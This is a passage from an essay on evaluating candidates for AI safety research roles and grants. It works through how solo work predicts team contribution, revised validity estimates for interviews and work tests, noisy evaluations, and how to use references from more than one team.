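If the carry-over from solo to team work is 0.5, P's expected contribution to a team is 0.5 × 1.55, or about 0.8 standard deviations above average. A funder who wants P to keep working alone can leave out the carry-over and expect 1.55, so the same three posts should count about twice as much for the funder as for an employer.

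P's rival, Q, has published nothing because Q's employer didn't allow it, so the empty record is no evidence about Q's ability. Two referees from different teams rate Q highly, and their average rating is 1.5 standard deviations above what such referees usually give. If such ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with team contribution (another invented figure), Q's expected contribution is 0.6 standard deviations above average.

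| Carry-over | P's expected contribution | Q's expected contribution | Chance that P would contribute more |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 70% |

Q ranks higher if the carry-over is below about 0.39, and P ranks higher if it is above that. The two are close even with a carry-over of 0.5, where a judge who chose P would pick the weaker team member 45% of the time, assuming normal distributions.

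If the carry-over were 0.2, even a hundred more posts proving that P was 2 standard deviations above average when working alone would put P's expected team contribution at only 0.4, still below Q's.

The exact reliability of a single piece matters less than the carry-over. P's figure of 0.77 would fall to 0.65 if that reliability were 0.2 instead of 1/3, and rise to 0.87 if it were 0.5. After three posts, the judge will usually learn more from finding out how P works with other people than from reading a fourth.

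Most judges can look for both kinds of evidence. Suppose P had references as good as Q's, and that posts and references were related only because both reflect what P adds to a team. P's expected contribution would then rise from 0.8, based on the posts alone, to about 1.2. The references would add much less if the referees had formed their opinion by reading P's best-known post.

The carry-over of 0.5 is a guess, although some evidence suggests that the true figure is above zero. *Teams* shows that, among economists with at least five solo articles, those with better solo work also tended to write better articles in pairs. Figures for other hiring methods suggest that the carry-over isn't very high.

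### How interviews and work tests compare

Psychologists call the correlation between scores on a hiring method and later job performance the method's validity. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the field had overestimated validity for decades.

The error came from how researchers corrected for selection, which makes a test look less useful among people already hired. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among its new staff is 0.60 of that among applicants, so researchers multiply the observed correlation by up to 1.67. They had applied this large correction to nearly every study, but about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the firm had chosen in some other way. Even if the old method correlated 0.5 with the new test, it would hardly narrow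 the range of scores, and the correction should usually be less than 10%.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the new validity estimates with those from a widely used 1998 summary. The last column gives a low but plausible figure, which the true validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Low but plausible |
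|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

With a carry-over of 0.5, three solo pieces correlate at 0.39 with team contribution, about the same as a job knowledge test. With a carry-over of 0.2, the correlation is 0.15, slightly worse than an unstructured interview. With 0.8, it is 0.62, far above anything in the table. That carry-over is probably too high, because three blog posts would be unlikely to predict so much better than methods designed for the purpose. The MATS selection data imply correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 between everything the applicants submitted and their mentors' later ratings.

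The new figures may be a little low, because Sackett and colleagues preferred not to correct for a narrowed range where they couldn't tell how much it had narrowed. The figures also cover many kinds of job, and most of the studies came before AI could do an applicant's take-home test.

Work samples no longer rank as the best predictor of job performance, but their predictive accuracy varies less between settings than that of structured interviews. Employers still have good reason to set a short, realistic task if they can stop applicants from handing it to an AI system, or if they let everyone use one.

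In a structured interview, judges ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by the same standard. They can easily do this with solo work by asking each candidate the same five questions about a piece that candidate wrote or built alone, and scoring each answer before moving on. This should be much more informative than a friendly chat about the candidate's blog.

Combining several methods also makes up for the weakness of each. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of one to five common methods. The average was 0.47 with the new figures, only slightly below the 0.51 with the old ones.

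### Noisy evaluations in AI safety

Interviews and trials in AI safety may be less accurate than these averages suggest. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) points out that most evaluators see little of a candidate's work. Reviewers in the first round for Berkeley's AI PhD programme were expected to spend about ten minutes on an application. Even a full day of interviews covers only a few hours of work, and a candidate may happen to have solved a similar coding problem the week before.

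A workshop organiser said in 2015 that Chan was probably not good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI twice rejected Chan's internship applications without an interview. Beth Barnes, who went on to run the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, reports that an AI lab once discussed firing her because people there weren't excited about her work.

These stories show that rejected people can do well, but not how often. Rejected researchers who went on to do poor work are less likely to appear in such a post. A rejection could be quite good evidence on average and still be misleading about Chan and Barnes.

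As a manager, Barnes felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She mainly wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to see than what they can already do. Their results also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. Trial results therefore reflect the manager and the setting as well as the candidate, so a judge comparing two trials should check that both people got similar help.

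The post also reports a rare check on first impressions. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions weren't too generous or too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The correlation between early and later ratings would be about 0.58 if both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, and close to zero if both had a standard deviation of 1.

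The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, and hindsight has probably made them look more accurate than they were. Even so, the two people who now seemed most promising had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The highest early ratings tended to stay the same or fall slightly, and low ones tended to rise, so a judge who had shrunk every first impression towards the average would have made smaller mistakes.

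### References from more than one team

Sackett and colleagues' table has no figure for references, although AI safety employers rely on them heavily. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main hiring signal was direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. These employers considered such evidence much richer than interviews or even publications. Senior researchers had so little time to supervise people that organisations felt they couldn't risk a bad hire.

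The interviews show what employers trust, but nobody checked whether the people they hired on that basis turned out better. Trusted colleagues tend to know people who have already worked in the right places. A newcomer in a city with no alignment group may have no such referee, in which case solo work is one of the few things a judge can use.

Like Nanda, these employers gave little weight to ordinary reference letters and wanted comparisons from people whose standards they knew. MATS Research proposes that mentors fill in a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Some employers found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people.

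Two referees are much more useful if they come from different teams. If each referee's rating has a correlation of 0.3 with a person's contribution, and the two agree only because both have seen that contribution, their average has a correlation of about 0.41 with it. If they worked on the same team, and its shared luck and gossip raise the correlation between their ratings to 0.7, the average reaches only about 0.33, so the second referee adds almost nothing. Referees from different teams also help with the problem that the surgeons illustrate, because together they have seen the person in more than one workplace.

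The best questions for referees are about specific events, because a detailed incident is harder to invent than general praise. A judge can ask what would have gone differently without this person, what a colleague had to fix afterwards, and how the person compares with the last three people in the same role. A referee can easily call someone brilliant, but would find it harder to make up an account of how that person found a bug in the evaluation code one week in March.

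Contribution statements are quick to read, but they are weaker evidence because, as with Huber and Lindner's paper, they don't show how much each author did or how well. They are most useful for deciding whom to call. If a statement credits one person with the evaluation code, the judge can ask a co-author what was difficult about it.

### Writing the assessment

A judge can fit all this on one page:

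1. State the decision. A grant for independent work needs no carry-over, while a job in a team does. Name the group of people with whom the candidate is being compared.
2. Rate three pieces, at least two of them chosen at random, before looking at their popularity. Get a second reader if possible. Remove whatever other people contributed, and shrink the result.
3. Work out the expected contribution with a carry-over of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the decision is the same each time, stop there.
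4. If it isn't, write down what would change the decision, then call two people from different teams or set a short paid project.
5. Record the final estimate, how uncertain it is and the main reason for it.

Almost any reference contains something that seems to confirm a first impression, so it matters that the judge writes down what would change the decision before making the calls. For P, the judge might write that the posts show an unusually careful experimenter, that nobody has yet described P on a shared project, and that P is slightly ahead of Q. Q would move ahead if two colleagues separately recalled rewriting P's code, or if the judge learned that a mentor designed two of the three experiments. The mentor's involvement would leave one piece of solo evidence, and even if that piece was 2 standard deviations above the norm, P's expected contribution would be 0.58, just below Q's 0.60.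 P's lead would widen if a former teammate remembered P finding the flaw in a joint result.

An employer that keeps these pages can compare them with how people did a year later and eventually replace the guess of 0.5 with its own estimate. Even with 50 hires, though, it could easily measure a true correlation of 0.39 between solo scores and team contribution as anything from 0.13 to 0.60, and the data would still exclude the people it rejected.
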